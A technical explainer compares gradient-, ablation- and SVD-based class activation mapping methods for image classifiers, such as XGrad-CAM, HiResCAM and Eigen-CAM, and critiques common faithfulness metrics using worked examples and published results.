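- Conservation: the totals of all the maps add up to the class score, so Σ_k w_k · Σ_ij A_k(i,j) = y_c.

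Weights can satisfy both exactly only if the drops add up to the score, which they generally don't in a head with ReLUs. Fu and colleagues therefore looked for weights that keep the combined violation small and can be found without running the head hundreds of times.

The identity provides one. Applying it before and after the removal of map k, then subtracting, gives

y_c − y_c^k = Σ_ij g_k(i,j) · A_k(i,j) + ζ_k

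The term ζ_k collects the changes that removing the map causes in the other maps' gradients and in ε. It is zero unless the removal switches some ReLU in the head on or off, or makes a max-pooling unit select a different input.

If ζ_k and ε are small enough to ignore, both axioms are satisfied by setting each map's total to its sum of gradient times activation. Solving for the weight gives XGrad-CAM:

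w_k = Σ_ij g_k(i,j) · A_k(i,j) / Σ_ij A_k(i,j)

XGrad-CAM weights each map by an average of the map's gradients, with each cell counted in proportion to the cell's activation. This takes only one backward pass, so XGrad-CAM needs about as much compute as Grad-CAM.

Suppose a map has cells (3, 1, 0, 0), and the head is a single linear layer that multiplies them by 2, 0, −1 and −1. The map contributes 6 to the class score, but Grad-CAM gives it a weight of 0 because the gradients average to 0. XGrad-CAM gives it a weight of 6/4 = 1.5, and so does the slope version of Ablation-CAM, since removing the map lowers the score by 6. The negative gradients are in cells where the map is inactive. They describe how the score would change if the filter's pattern appeared there, which is irrelevant to this picture.

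The same reasoning shows which methods must agree for which heads. "Ablation" in this table means the slope version.

| Head after the target layer | Grad-CAM and ablation | XGrad-CAM and ablation | Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP, then one linear layer | same | same | same |
| GAP, then several layers with ReLUs | can differ | can differ | same |
| One linear layer without GAP | can differ | same | can differ |
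| Several layers with ReLUs, without GAP | can differ | can differ | can differ |

In the second row, the score depends only on each map's mean, so the gradients are equal across the map's cells and it makes no difference how a method averages them. The gradient can still differ from the effect of removing the map, because removal can switch ReLUs on or off. In the third row, there are no ReLUs to switch, so XGrad-CAM and ablation agree exactly.

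### How large are the neglected terms?

Fu and colleagues measured ε and ζ_k on 1,000 images in the last spatial layers of five networks, including AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-101, and found both small on average. In the earlier layers of VGG-16, ε was large. XGrad-CAM is therefore a reasonable substitute for ablation in the last spatial layer but a poor one in earlier layers. For some maps, ζ_k was large compared with the drop in score, but these were mostly maps whose removal hardly changed the score, so the errors had little effect on the heatmap.

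The next table lists the sensitivity errors for VGG-16 (the mismatches from the previous section) alongside the conservation errors. The conservation error is the gap between the class score and the sum of all the maps' totals, divided by the size of the score and averaged over the images.

| Method | Sensitivity error | Conservation error |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.313 | 0.303 |
| Ablation-CAM, slope | 0 | 0.145 |
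| XGrad-CAM | 0.085 | 0.051 |

Both errors for Grad-CAM++ were far above 1. The sensitivity errors in an earlier version of the paper, 0.030 for Grad-CAM and 0.008 for XGrad-CAM, are not comparable with those in the later version. They are much smaller because the earlier version averaged the raw mismatches without dividing them by the drops.

The slope version of Ablation-CAM has a sensitivity error of 0 by definition, because it sets each map's weighted total equal to the drop in class score when that map is removed. The zero is therefore not evidence that ablation is more faithful. The measure also assumes that removing one map at a time is the right test of importance. The published fraction satisfies the axiom only for maps whose cells add up to y_c.

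XGrad-CAM's figures are more informative because they give the sizes of the two terms it neglects. Its totals differ from the drops by exactly ζ_k, the side effects of removing maps, and from the class score by exactly ε, the contribution of the biases. In the last layer of VGG-16, ζ_k amounts to 8.5% of the drops on average and ε to 5.1% of the class score, so a single backward pass gives most of what ablation measures there.

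Grad-CAM's errors probably overstate how different its heatmaps look. The axioms compare totals on an absolute scale, but software rescales every heatmap before displaying it. If Grad-CAM gave every map 70% of its correct weight, both of its errors would be about 0.3, but the displayed heatmap would be identical to one made with the correct weights. The paper does not separate this harmless scaling error from errors in the relative weights.

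A more basic limitation is that neither axiom constrains where the heat falls. In the earlier example, a 2 by 2 map has a 3 in the top-left and bottom-right corners, and the head multiplies the top-left cell by 2 and does not use the rest. XGrad-CAM and the slope version of Ablation-CAM both give this map a weight of 1, so the heatmap has a 3 in the same two corners. Its total of 6 equals both the class score and the drop in score when the map is removed. Both axioms therefore hold exactly, even though half of the heat is on a cell that the head does not use.

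### What averaging the gradients discards

As Draelos and Carin point out, a single weight can only preserve a map's pattern or, if negative, invert it everywhere. The gradients of the class score may be positive in one part of the map and negative in another, and averaging them removes that information. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also derived the resulting misplaced heat mathematically for Grad-CAM in a simple masked network at initialisation, so it can occur without training.

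HiResCAM, their alternative, skips the averaging:

M_c(i,j) = Σ_k g_k(i,j) · A_k(i,j)

For the map with two active corners, this gives 6 at the top left and 0 at the bottom right. If the head is a single linear layer, the gradient in each cell is the layer's weight for that cell. HiResCAM's products are then the terms that the head adds to get the class score, so the heatmap divides the score, apart from the constant b, exactly among the cells. The HiResCAM paper uses this to prove that the method highlights only places that raised the score.

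For such a head, the value in each cell of the HiResCAM heatmap also equals the drop in class score from setting all the feature maps to zero at that location. HiResCAM is then a form of ablation that removes locations instead of whole maps. This seems more natural, since a heatmap is meant to show where the evidence lies.

HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM add up the same products of gradient and activation, so each map's total is the same in both, and HiResCAM would get the same errors as XGrad-CAM on Fu and colleagues' axioms. They differ only in how they spread the total over the cells.

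The guarantee does not hold for networks with more than one fully connected layer, because their gradients depend on which ReLUs are active and part of the score moves into ε. Draelos and Carin know of no gradient-based method with such a guarantee for every architecture. For sensitive applications, they recommend using the original CAM with a GAP network or HiResCAM with a network that ends in one fully connected layer.

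They modified a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 to end in a single fully connected layer without GAP, then measured how far Grad-CAM's heatmaps were from the places the networks had used on 1,449 images from PASCAL VOC. In the ResNet variant, the average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. HiResCAM's distance was always 0, as the proof guarantees.

It is hard to tell from these distances what a viewer would notice. A survey by Draelos and Carin helps more. They showed crowd workers 250 pairs of heatmaps from the ResNet variant without saying which method had produced which. For 16 of the 20 classes, the workers picked Grad-CAM's highlighted area as the larger one more often than HiResCAM's. The split was 71% to 14% for dogs but 22% to 68% for potted plants, so averaging doesn't always enlarge the heatmap.

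In medicine, a misleading heatmap might lead a doctor to reject a sound classifier. In examples from chest CT scans, Grad-CAM's heatmaps for two lung abnormalities made it look as if the network had relied on the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM's heatmaps for the same network and scans highlighted the lungs.

Cai reaches the same formula from the Shapley values of the grid's locations. He approximates the head by its tangent at the actual activations, which treats the gradients as constant. Restoring a location then changes the score by the same amount whichever other locations are already present, so averaging over all possible orders doesn't alter that amount. Each location's Shapley value is therefore its sum of gradient times activation, as in HiResCAM. Grad-CAM replaces the gradients with their mean, so it generally doesn't give these values unless the target layer feeds GAP.

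Cai defends averaging on the grounds that gradients can be noisy or vanish, while the feature maps reliably preserve the layout of the image. Using one weight per map keeps more of that layout and limits the damage from a bad gradient in any single cell. This argument is reasonable when the gradients are noisy, but they are exact when the head is a single linear layer, so averaging them only loses information.

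### A proof about first-order error

*SVD-Fusion CAM* measures the loss. The matrix G contains the gradients, with one row for each cell and one column for each feature map. The matrix W has the same shape and contains the weights that a method applies. For HiResCAM, W equals G. For Grad-CAM, each column of W repeats the mean of the corresponding column of G.

Now change the activations slightly, by ΔA. The class score changes by approximately the sum of G times ΔA over all entries. If the weights stay fixed, the heatmap's total changes by the sum of W times ΔA. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the difference between the two is at most

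‖G − W‖ · ‖ΔA‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A method whose W is close to G therefore has a heatmap whose total responds to small changes much as the class score does.

Grad-CAM's W has rank one, so all its columns are multiples of a single spatial pattern, which is always flat, with the same value in every cell. By the Eckart-Young-Mirsky theorem, singular value decomposition gives the rank-one matrix closest to G. Since Grad-CAM's matrix is one of the rank-one candidates, its bound can never be lower than the bound for the closest matrix. The two bounds are equal only if the flat pattern is itself a dominant pattern in the gradients, as it is when the target layer feeds GAP directly.

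For the map with gradients of 2, 0, 0 and 0, Grad-CAM uses the average, 0.5, in every cell, and ‖G − W‖ is about 1.73. With a weight of zero, ‖G − W‖ would be 2, so the average captures little of this gradient. Real gradients are not flat either. The paper found that the best single pattern accounts for only 30–35% of the squared gradient on real images, so the flat pattern cannot account for more than that.

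The proof is correct, but it doesn't fully support the abstract's claim that Grad-CAM has a larger error than any rank-one estimate, because it compares Grad-CAM only with the best one. The result also concerns a worst-case bound, so Grad-CAM may do better for a particular change in the activations.

More importantly, the bound covers only small changes. On the flat part of a saturated score, every gradient is zero, so HiResCAM produces a blank heatmap with a first-order error of zero. We can therefore use the proof to rank ways of using gradients, but not to justify choosing gradients over ablation. Even among gradient methods, a smaller error is not the paper's only goal, since its own method discards most of the gradient and locates objects better than HiResCAM.

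### Mixing the two kinds of weight

Another response is to combine both measurements, as Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *FD-CAM*, do. They argue that gradient weights are better at telling classes apart, while weights based on score changes are more faithful. Their method works as follows:

1. For each feature map, find the 5% of maps most similar to it, using cosine similarity between their cells. In VGG-16's last convolutional layer, that is about 26 maps.
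2. Switch the whole group off and record the drop in the class's score. Then switch off everything except the group and record the score that remains. The average of the two is s_k.
3. Compute Grad-CAM's weight, α_k.
4. Rescale the s_k and the α_k separately so that each set runs from 0 to 1, then combine them as w_k = α_k · e^(s_k) − 0.5.

FD-CAM keeps the whole group's result, so it avoids the redundancy problem from the previous section whenever the interchangeable maps are similar enough to share a group. But it needs two runs of the head for every map, while Ablation-CAM needs one.

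The formula for combining the weights is harder to justify. The ablation result multiplies the gradient weight, so it cannot raise the weight of a map whose gradient has vanished. With the earlier score of min(1, s_1 + s_2) + 0.1 × s_3, activations of 1.5, 0.2 and 1, and each map in its own group, the gradients are 0, 0 and 0.1, so the rescaled α values are 0, 0 and 1. The first map gets a weight of −0.5 although it supplies most of the score, and the third map gets 0.5. FD-CAM therefore fails on this saturated head just as Grad-CAM does. The map with the lowest gradient weight in an image always gets −0.5, even if its gradient is positive, so FD-CAM, unlike XGrad-CAM and HiResCAM, doesn't reduce to the original CAM on a GAP network.

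Li and colleagues tested the method on VGG-16 with 2,000 ImageNet pictures. They deleted the hottest parts of each picture first, or inserted them first into an empty one, and tracked the network's confidence. The overall score is the insertion result minus the deletion result, and higher is better.

| Weights | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.424 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.439 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.449 |
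| FD-CAM without grouping or switching on | 0.418 |
| FD-CAM without switching on | 0.438 |
| Full FD-CAM | 0.453 |

The full method beats Ablation-CAM by only 0.004. Mixing gradients with plain single-map ablation scored 0.418, lower than either Grad-CAM or Ablation-CAM alone. The improvement came from the grouping and from the test with only the group switched on, so these results don't support mixing by itself. Without the constant of 0.5, the full method's overall score falls to 0.439.

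The case for mixing is stronger when a picture contains several classes. On PASCAL VOC, Li and colleagues checked whether the hottest point for each class fell inside a box around an object of that class. It did 83.7% of the time for FD-CAM, 81.2% for Grad-CAM and 58.2% for Ablation-CAM. They attribute Ablation-CAM's result to classes with low scores, where removing a map may barely change the score. That explanation is incomplete, because if all the drops shrank by the same factor, rescaling the heatmap would cancel the change. If the code they ran divides by a class score that can be negative, the reversed signs described in the previous section could also explain some of the misses. Fu and colleagues, who used the slope version, found almost no difference between Ablation-CAM and Grad-CAM when they asked people which class a heatmap showed.

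## How does Eigen-CAM make a heatmap without a class score?

Eigen-CAM weights each feature map by its share in the strongest pattern of activation across the target layer. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin find this pattern with singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard method for breaking a table of numbers into simpler tables. The calculation doesn't use the classifier's final layers, so replacing them wouldn't change the heatmap.

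### From feature maps to one direction

The method first rearranges the target layer into a table, A, with one row for each location and one column for each channel. For VGG-16's last convolutional layer, the table has 196 rows and 512 columns. For the "cat" and "dog" example from the earlier sections, it is small:

| Location | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 |
| Top right | 2 | 2 |
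| Bottom left | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 4 |

Each row is also a point on a graph, with channel 1 on the horizontal axis and channel 2 on the vertical axis. We can measure each point's position along any straight line through the origin by dropping a perpendicular from the point to the line and measuring from the origin to where it lands. SVD finds the line with the largest sum of squared positions. Along the horizontal axis, the positions are 4, 2, 0 and 0, and their squares add up to 20. Along the diagonal, the three active locations all have a position of 2.83, and the squares add up to 24, which is the maximum.

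An arrow of length one, the first right singular vector V_1, gives the direction of this line. Here V_1 = (0.71, 0.71), so a location's position is 0.71 times its channel 1 value plus 0.71 times its channel 2 value. The heatmap is the grid of these positions:

M = A V_1 = Σ_k V_1(k) · A_k

This is the common CAM formula, with the entries of V_1 as the channel weights. In the example, the rescaled heatmap has 1 and 1 in the top row and 0 and 1 in the bottom row. The class-specific weights put the hot spot at the top left for "cat" and at the bottom right for "dog". Eigen-CAM highlights both places, whichever class the user asks about. In Hugging Face's *eigen_cam.py*, a copy of the pytorch-grad-cam version, the function receives the target class but passes only the activations to the decomposition.

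The full decomposition is A = U S V^T. The columns of V are directions like V_1, all perpendicular to one another. The columns of U are the matching patterns over the locations, and S contains the strength of each pair, its singular value. Each pair, multiplied by its strength, gives a table the size of A, and these tables add up to A. *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* describes the first few as the most important parts of the original. In the example, the first one accounts for 24 of the 40 units of squared activation, or 60%. (The original Eigen-CAM paper calls the columns of V "left" singular vectors. Chung and Ying (2025), in *Seg-Eigen-CAM*, restate the method with the correct name.)

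One way to find the weights in V_1 is to start with equal weights and add up the weighted maps. Each channel then gets a new weight equal to its overlap with that sum, calculated by multiplying the two grids cell by cell and adding up the products. These two steps repeat until the proportions between the weights stop changing. Each channel's weight is then proportional to its overlap with the finished heatmap, so a channel gets a large weight if it is strongly active in many cells, especially where other channels are active too.

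### The reasons for leaving out the class

Bany Muhammad and Yeasin divide a network into convolutional layers that extract features and fully connected layers that classify them. The features can be sound even when the classification is wrong. In their view, methods that send gradients or other quantities back from the output assume that the classifier is right, and give distorted heatmaps when it isn't. They also object that gradients are noisy, and that Grad-CAM favours large gradients regardless of redundancy among the features. (They add that Grad-CAM uses only positive gradients, which is a mistake. Its average includes the negative ones.)

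In one example from the Eigen-CAM paper, VGG-16 labelled a photograph "dogsled" with 54% confidence, with "collie" second at 13%. Eigen-CAM's heatmap highlights the collie, which helps locate the dog but doesn't explain why the network chose "dogsled". A faithful heatmap for a wrong answer should show the evidence that misled the network, so the argument about misclassified images supports Eigen-CAM more as a way of locating objects than as an explanation.

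Eigen-CAM relies on Bany Muhammad and Yeasin's assumption that training preserves relevant features and smooths out the rest, so that the strongest pattern in the last convolutional layer is a relevant one. This is partly reasonable, since training shapes these features for classification. But a feature that helps with some of ImageNet's 1,000 classes may be irrelevant to the class in question. A strong activation can also have little effect on any class score if the classification head gives it a small weight.

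Bany Muhammad and Yeasin correctly describe Eigen-CAM as class-independent in their 2020 paper, but they call it "class discriminative" in the abstract of the 2021 journal version.

### When the strongest pattern is the background

Suppose a target layer has four locations and two channels. Channel 1 responds to a background texture and has the values (3, 3, 0, 0). Channel 2 responds to the object and has the values (0, 0, 2, 0). The class score is the mean of channel 2, so the texture does not affect it.

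| Method | Weight of channel 1 | Weight of channel 2 | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0 | 0.25 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |

The squared activations add up to 18 for channel 1 and 4 for channel 2, and the two channels are never active in the same place. With the procedure above, the two weights start out equal, then channel 1's weight becomes 4.5, about 20 and about 91 times as large as channel 2's. In the limit, V_1 = (1, 0), so the object vanishes from the heatmap even though it supplies the whole class score.

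The object disappears completely only because the channels don't overlap. If channel 2 were also weakly active at the second location, with values (0, 1, 2, 0), the heatmap values would be 0.93, 1, 0.14 and 0. With hundreds of overlapping channels, an object is more likely to appear faintly than to disappear.

The heatmap also depends on details unrelated to the decision, such as how many filters respond to the same pattern. If five filters responded to the object in the same way, their squared activations would add up to 20, and the heatmap would show only the object. Redundancy, which Bany Muhammad and Yeasin criticize in Grad-CAM, therefore affects Eigen-CAM directly, because every filter that duplicates a pattern strengthens it.

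The scale of a channel also affects Eigen-CAM's heatmap. Tripling the output of the object filter and dividing its weight in the head by three leaves every class score unchanged for every image. But channel 2 becomes (0, 0, 6, 0), its squared activation rises to 36, and Eigen-CAM's heatmap moves from the texture to the object. Grad-CAM's heatmap doesn't change, because the gradient falls by the same factor as the activation rises. The published fraction in Ablation-CAM doesn't correct for this scaling, since the drop in score stays the same while the map it multiplies triples, but it still gives an irrelevant channel a weight of zero.

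### Centring and the sign of the heatmap

After a ReLU, no activation is negative. If a candidate for V_1 mixes positive and negative entries, making them all positive cannot reduce the total of the squared positions, because terms that partly cancelled now add up. So there is always a best direction with no negative entries. Its heatmap has no negative cells, and the final ReLU of the common formula changes nothing. Unlike Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM, Eigen-CAM therefore never subtracts one map from another.

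However, V_1 and −V_1 describe the same line, and SVD does not determine which one the software returns. If it returns −V_1, every cell of the heatmap is zero or negative, and a ReLU leaves it blank. Reversing the sign when the cells add up to a negative number fixes this.

Some software instead subtracts each channel's mean before the decomposition, which is normal in principal component analysis (PCA), according to the DS100 course notes. With this centring, V_1 is the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most around their average, rather than the direction in which they are largest, measured from zero. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin refer to principal components, but their equations do not include a centring step.

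The code in Datature's *Understanding Your YOLOv8 model with Eigen-CAM*, a tutorial that credits pytorch-grad-cam with the original implementation, does centre the activations. According to a comment in the code, the image otherwise comes out negative. Reversing the sign would fix that, whereas centring makes a wrong sign harder to correct. Each centred column sums to zero, so the heatmap does too, and it contains both positive and negative cells whichever sign the first principal component has.

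In the texture example, centring changes V_1 to (0.92, −0.38) or its opposite. The possible heatmaps are:

| Sign returned | Before ReLU | After ReLU and rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| V_1 | 1.58, 1.58, −1.96, −1.19 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| −V_1 | −1.58, −1.58, 1.96, 1.19 | 0, 0, 1, 0.61 |

One heatmap shows the background, and the other shows the object along with considerable heat at the fourth location, where neither filter responded. Neither heatmap looks obviously wrong, so a user would have no warning that one was inverted.

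Chung and Ying cite a remedy by Bro and colleagues, which chooses the sign that best aligns the singular vector with the data. Another option is to take the absolute value of the Eigen-CAM projection, as the ablation code on Hugging Face does to make the rough mask that decides which maps to skip. This works for a mask of everything active, but it merges the positive and negative parts of the projection, which may be different objects.

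Activation functions that let through small negative values, such as Swish, cause the same problem even without centring. *SVD-Fusion CAM* tested Eigen-CAM on networks with these functions and did not correct the sign, so inverted heatmaps may explain some of Eigen-CAM's poor results there.

### The second component

The second column of V is the direction perpendicular to V_1 that captures the most of what V_1 leaves out. In the texture example, this direction is channel 2 alone, so the second heatmap shows the object missing from the first. In one figure by Bany Muhammad and Yeasin, the heatmaps from the first and second components of the same photograph also support different categories.

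For the "cat" and "dog" table, the second direction is (0.71, −0.71). It gives 2.83 at the top left, −2.83 at the bottom right and zero elsewhere. After ReLU, the heatmap shows only the place that favours "cat" or, if the sign is reversed, only the one that favours "dog". Centring makes this the first direction, so a user who asks about "cat" in software that centres may get a heatmap of the dog.

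A component's number has no mathematical connection to a class, although Datature's tutorial treats successive components as heatmaps for different classes. One component can combine several objects or split a single object into parts. *CAManim* (2023) shows a picture of a dog and a cat in which Eigen-CAM highlighted the dog when the target class was the cat. To choose another component, the user would need to know where the cat is, which the paper describes as hand-engineering and data leakage. A heatmap chosen this way is not evidence that the network used the cat.

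*GFR-CAM* (2025) also criticises PCA-based methods for producing a single dominant explanation in scenes with several objects. It builds a hierarchy of maps with the Gram-Schmidt procedure, which removes from each new vector whatever the earlier ones contain. This helps show more of what the layer responds to, but the method doesn't use gradients either.

### Computing cost

Eigen-CAM needs one forward pass and one decomposition, with no backward pass and no repeated runs of the head. For a table with N locations and K channels, the computation for the decomposition grows with N × K times the smaller of the two. For VGG-16 that product is about 20 million, while a forward pass takes about 15 billion multiplications. *LowRank-CAM* (Thota, Nagaraju and Korra) applies SVD to the stacked activation maps for a similar reason, to avoid the forward pass that Score-CAM, an earlier method, requires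 for every map.

An inefficient implementation can cancel this advantage. *SVD-Fusion CAM* measured 4.0 seconds per image for its version of Eigen-CAM and 0.9 seconds for Grad-CAM. Its code used a 1,280 × 1,280 table, with a row and a column for each channel, although the target layer had only 64 locations. *SVD-Fusion CAM* acknowledges that decomposing the activations directly would take less computation.

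### Variants that bring back the class

*KPCA-CAM* (Karmani, Sivakaran and colleagues, 2024) replaces ordinary PCA with kernel PCA, which can capture curved as well as straight patterns in the activations. Like Eigen-CAM, it uses only the activations. A method has to include something from the head to make the heatmap depend on the class, and most variants use the gradients of the class score.

Eigen-Grad-CAM multiplies each activation by its gradient before the decomposition, as the code in Hugging Face's *eigen_grad_cam.py* shows. In the texture example, the gradients for channel 1 are zero, so its column becomes zero and the heatmap shows the object. PyPI's *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch*, the download page for pytorch-grad-cam, describes Eigen-Grad-CAM's heatmaps as similar to Grad-CAM's but cleaner.

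Eigen-Grad-CAM can still highlight evidence against a class as if it were evidence for it. In a GAP network, all the cells of a map have the same gradient, so a negative gradient reverses the sign of the map's whole column. The SVD then reverses the sign of the matching entry of V_1, and the two reversals cancel in the heatmap. Suppose the class score is the mean of channel 2 minus the mean of channel 1, so that the texture now counts against the class. Both channels have gradients of the same size, so Eigen-Grad-CAM gives the same heatmap as Eigen-CAM and highlights the texture, whereas Grad-CAM highlights only the object.

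The eigen_smooth option in pytorch-grad-cam reduces noise by replacing the sum of the weighted maps with their first component, but this also discards the sign of the weights. If a user turns it on for Ablation-CAM, a map whose removal raises the class score counts as much as one whose removal lowers it by the same amount.

Chung and Ying's method, made for networks that label every pixel, multiplies the activations by the absolute values of the gradients, then decomposes the result and corrects the sign. If the activations come from a ReLU, taking absolute values keeps every product non-negative, but it removes the distinction between evidence for and against the class.

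Other methods decompose the gradients and leave the activations for the final weighted sum. *SVD-Fusion CAM* describes two that reduce the result to one weight per channel:

- SVD-Grad-CAM treats each channel's grid of gradients as a separate table, keeps its strongest pattern and averages that pattern into a weight. The decomposition serves only to remove noise. If the gradients are the same in every cell, there is nothing to remove, and the weight equals Grad-CAM's.
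- PCG-CAM centres each channel's gradients over the locations and finds the main spatial pattern that the channels share. A channel's weight is the overlap between its original gradients and that pattern. The method then takes the absolute value of the finished heatmap. If the target layer feeds GAP directly, centring turns every gradient into zero, so there is no pattern to find.

*SVD-Fusion CAM* compared these methods on brain scans with tumours and on PASCAL VOC photographs. It also tested a simpler version that uses the first right singular vector of the gradient table as channel weights. In the table below, "lift" is the share of heat inside the marked target divided by the target's share of the image, so a uniform heatmap scores 1. "Peak" is how often the hottest point fell inside the target.

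| Channel weights | Lift, scans | Peak, scans | Lift, VOC | Peak, VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.65 | 19.9% | 1.53 | 89.0% |
| SVD-Grad-CAM | 1.63 | 20.5% | 1.54 | 90.0% |
| PCG-CAM | 1.64 | 24.6% | 1.42 | 86.3% |
| First singular vector, sign as returned | 0.02 | 0.9% | 0.38 | 31.2% |
| First singular vector, sign corrected | 1.87 | 22.2% | 1.60 | 90.5% |

Correcting the sign matters far more here than the choice of decomposition. The software returned a vector pointing against the average gradient for every brain scan and for 90.7% of the photographs. The sign is arbitrary but not random, because a routine follows a convention, and that convention can be wrong almost every time. PCG-CAM is similarly fragile. Without the absolute value, its score for overlap with labelled regions fell from 47.6 to 10.2.

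To correct the sign, the researchers compared the singular vector with Grad-CAM's weights, so the row with the best lift still depends on the average it was meant to replace. Their own method doesn't need this correction because it multiplies the spatial pattern from U by the channel pattern from V, and reversing both signs leaves the product unchanged. Each channel then gets a grid of weights instead of a single number, as in HiResCAM.

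## How is faithfulness measured, and where do the measures mislead?

Researchers usually measure faithfulness by hiding parts of the image and recording the classifier's confidence. If the heatmap is faithful, confidence should stay high when only the highlighted parts are visible and fall when those parts are hidden. These tests need only the heatmap and the classifier, so they work for any heatmap method. However, the scores also depend on how much of the image the heatmap highlights and on what replaces the hidden pixels.

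### Keeping or masking the highlighted region

*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2018) introduced three of the common measures. To compute them, one multiplies the picture by the heatmap, so the hottest pixels keep their full brightness and the coldest turn black. The model's confidence is p for the full picture and q for the dimmed one. Cai also uses the reverse test, which masks the highlighted region and keeps the rest, giving confidence r.

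| Measure | Formula | Better | Is the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop | mean of max(0, p − q) / p | lower | sufficient? |
| Rate of increase | share of images with q > p | higher | sufficient? |
| Win percentage | share of images where q is higher than a rival's | higher | sufficient? |
| Average drop in deletion | mean of (p − r) / p | higher | necessary? |

Suppose two methods, A and B, produce these results on three images:

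| Image | p | q for A | q for B | r for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.09 |

A's drops are 50%, 0% and 10%, an average of 20%. B's are 25%, 10% and 20%, an average of about 18%. B has the better average, but A has the smaller drop on two of the three images, and only A increases the confidence on any image. Masking A's region removes 75%, 30% and 90% of the confidence, an average of 65%.

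Papers differ in how they compute average drop. For image 1, the formula above gives A a drop of 50%. Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, leave out the division, which would give 0.4. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, print a formula that divides by q, which would give 100%.

### Deletion and insertion curves

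A single mask tests only one version of the highlighted region. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two tests that use the whole ranking of pixels. The deletion test removes pixels from the picture, hottest first, and plots the network's confidence against the share removed. If the prediction depends on the hottest pixels, confidence falls quickly, so a small area under the curve is better. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred picture and adds the original pixels, hottest first. A large area is better in this test because a few pixels were enough to restore confidence.

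For example, an image might be divided into four equal patches. If the model's confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0 as the patches disappear one by one, the area under the deletion curve is 0.21. If it rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.7, 0.75 and 0.8 as they return, the area under the insertion curve is 0.59.

Deletion tests necessity and insertion tests sufficiency, so a heatmap can score well on one and badly on the other. Suppose a picture has two patches with a cat in each, and the network is fully confident as long as it sees one cat. Either patch is sufficient, so neither is necessary. The deletion curve runs 1, 1, 0 and the insertion curve 0, 1, 1, so the area under each is 0.75, which is good for insertion and bad for deletion. If the network instead needs both patches, both areas are 0.25, which is bad for insertion and good for deletion. The order in which the heatmap ranks the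 patches makes no difference in either case. The areas therefore depend on the picture and the network as well as the heatmap, and only comparisons on the same pictures and network are meaningful.

According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharp heatmaps tend to do better on deletion and spread-out ones on insertion, where a wider map brings in more secondary evidence. The paper prefers deletion because the early steps of that test stay close to the original picture. Nieradzik and colleagues show one photograph for which deletion and insertion rank different methods first out of four.

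### Larger highlighted areas

Average drop favours heatmaps that highlight a larger area, because a network shown more of the image usually loses less confidence. This probably explains much of the early success of Grad-CAM++. On VGG-16 and ImageNet, Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured an average drop of 36.8% for Grad-CAM++ and 46.6% for Grad-CAM, and Grad-CAM++ had the smaller drop on 71% of the images.

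Grad-CAM++ uses only the positive gradients and gives each cell its own coefficient. Its weights are never negative, so no feature map can reduce the heat that another adds. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues included negative gradients, the average drop on PASCAL VOC rose from 19.5% to 32.4%, worse than Grad-CAM's 28.5%. They concluded that positive gradients are critical for judging a map's importance, but the result is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that Grad-CAM++ scored better than Grad-CAM because its heatmaps were larger. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, found that the average heat on VGG-16 was 26% of the maximum for Grad-CAM++ and 16% for Grad-CAM.

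Desai and Ramaswamy removed this advantage by keeping the same number of pixels for every method. The table lists the average drop in confidence they report for each method on VGG-16.

| Pixels kept | Ablation-CAM | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hottest 20% | 41.52% | 45.15% | 61.33% |
| Hottest 30% | 38.85% | 43.36% | 60.01% |
| Hottest 50% | 34.45% | 40.28% | 53.29% |

With equal areas, Grad-CAM++ falls from first place to a distant last, though not on every network. On AlexNet, with the hottest 20% of pixels, Desai and Ramaswamy measured 78.2% for Grad-CAM++ and 80.7% for Grad-CAM.

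Chattopadhyay and colleagues had considered this objection. They cut each heatmap off at a series of quantiles and found Grad-CAM++ at least as good as Grad-CAM at every one. This conflicts with the table above, and neither paper resolves the conflict. The way they calculated the quantiles may explain it. They describe them as quantiles of the "explanation region", and if that means only the highlighted part of the picture, the top fifth of a larger region still covers more pixels.

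The heatmap's brightness has a similar effect when each pixel of the picture is multiplied by its heatmap value. Taking the square root of every value turns a heatmap of 1, 0.25, 0.04 and 0 into 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The ranking of the pixels is the same, but the network receives a brighter picture, so its confidence will probably drop less. Deletion and insertion curves avoid this problem because they use only the ranking.

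These details make it risky to compare numbers across papers. For Grad-CAM on VGG-16 and ImageNet, Chattopadhyay and colleagues report an average drop of 46.6%, while Poppi and colleagues report 66.4%.

### A good score for an uninformative heatmap

Poppi and colleagues demonstrated an extreme case of the area problem with Fake-CAM, a heatmap that is 1 everywhere except for a 0 in the top-left corner. It contains no information about the classifier, but masking an image with it leaves the image almost unchanged. On VGG-16, it beat Score-CAM, the best real method in the comparison, with an average drop of 0.15% against 26.1% and a rate of increase of 45.5% against 24.8%.

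The rate of increase is so high because it counts any rise, however small, and changing one corner raises the confidence about as often as it lowers it. *JAFAR* (2025), a paper on sharpening feature maps, reports average gain alongside the older measures. Average gain uses the size of the rise, so a change from 0.800 to 0.801 adds almost nothing to it but counts as a full success for the rate of increase.

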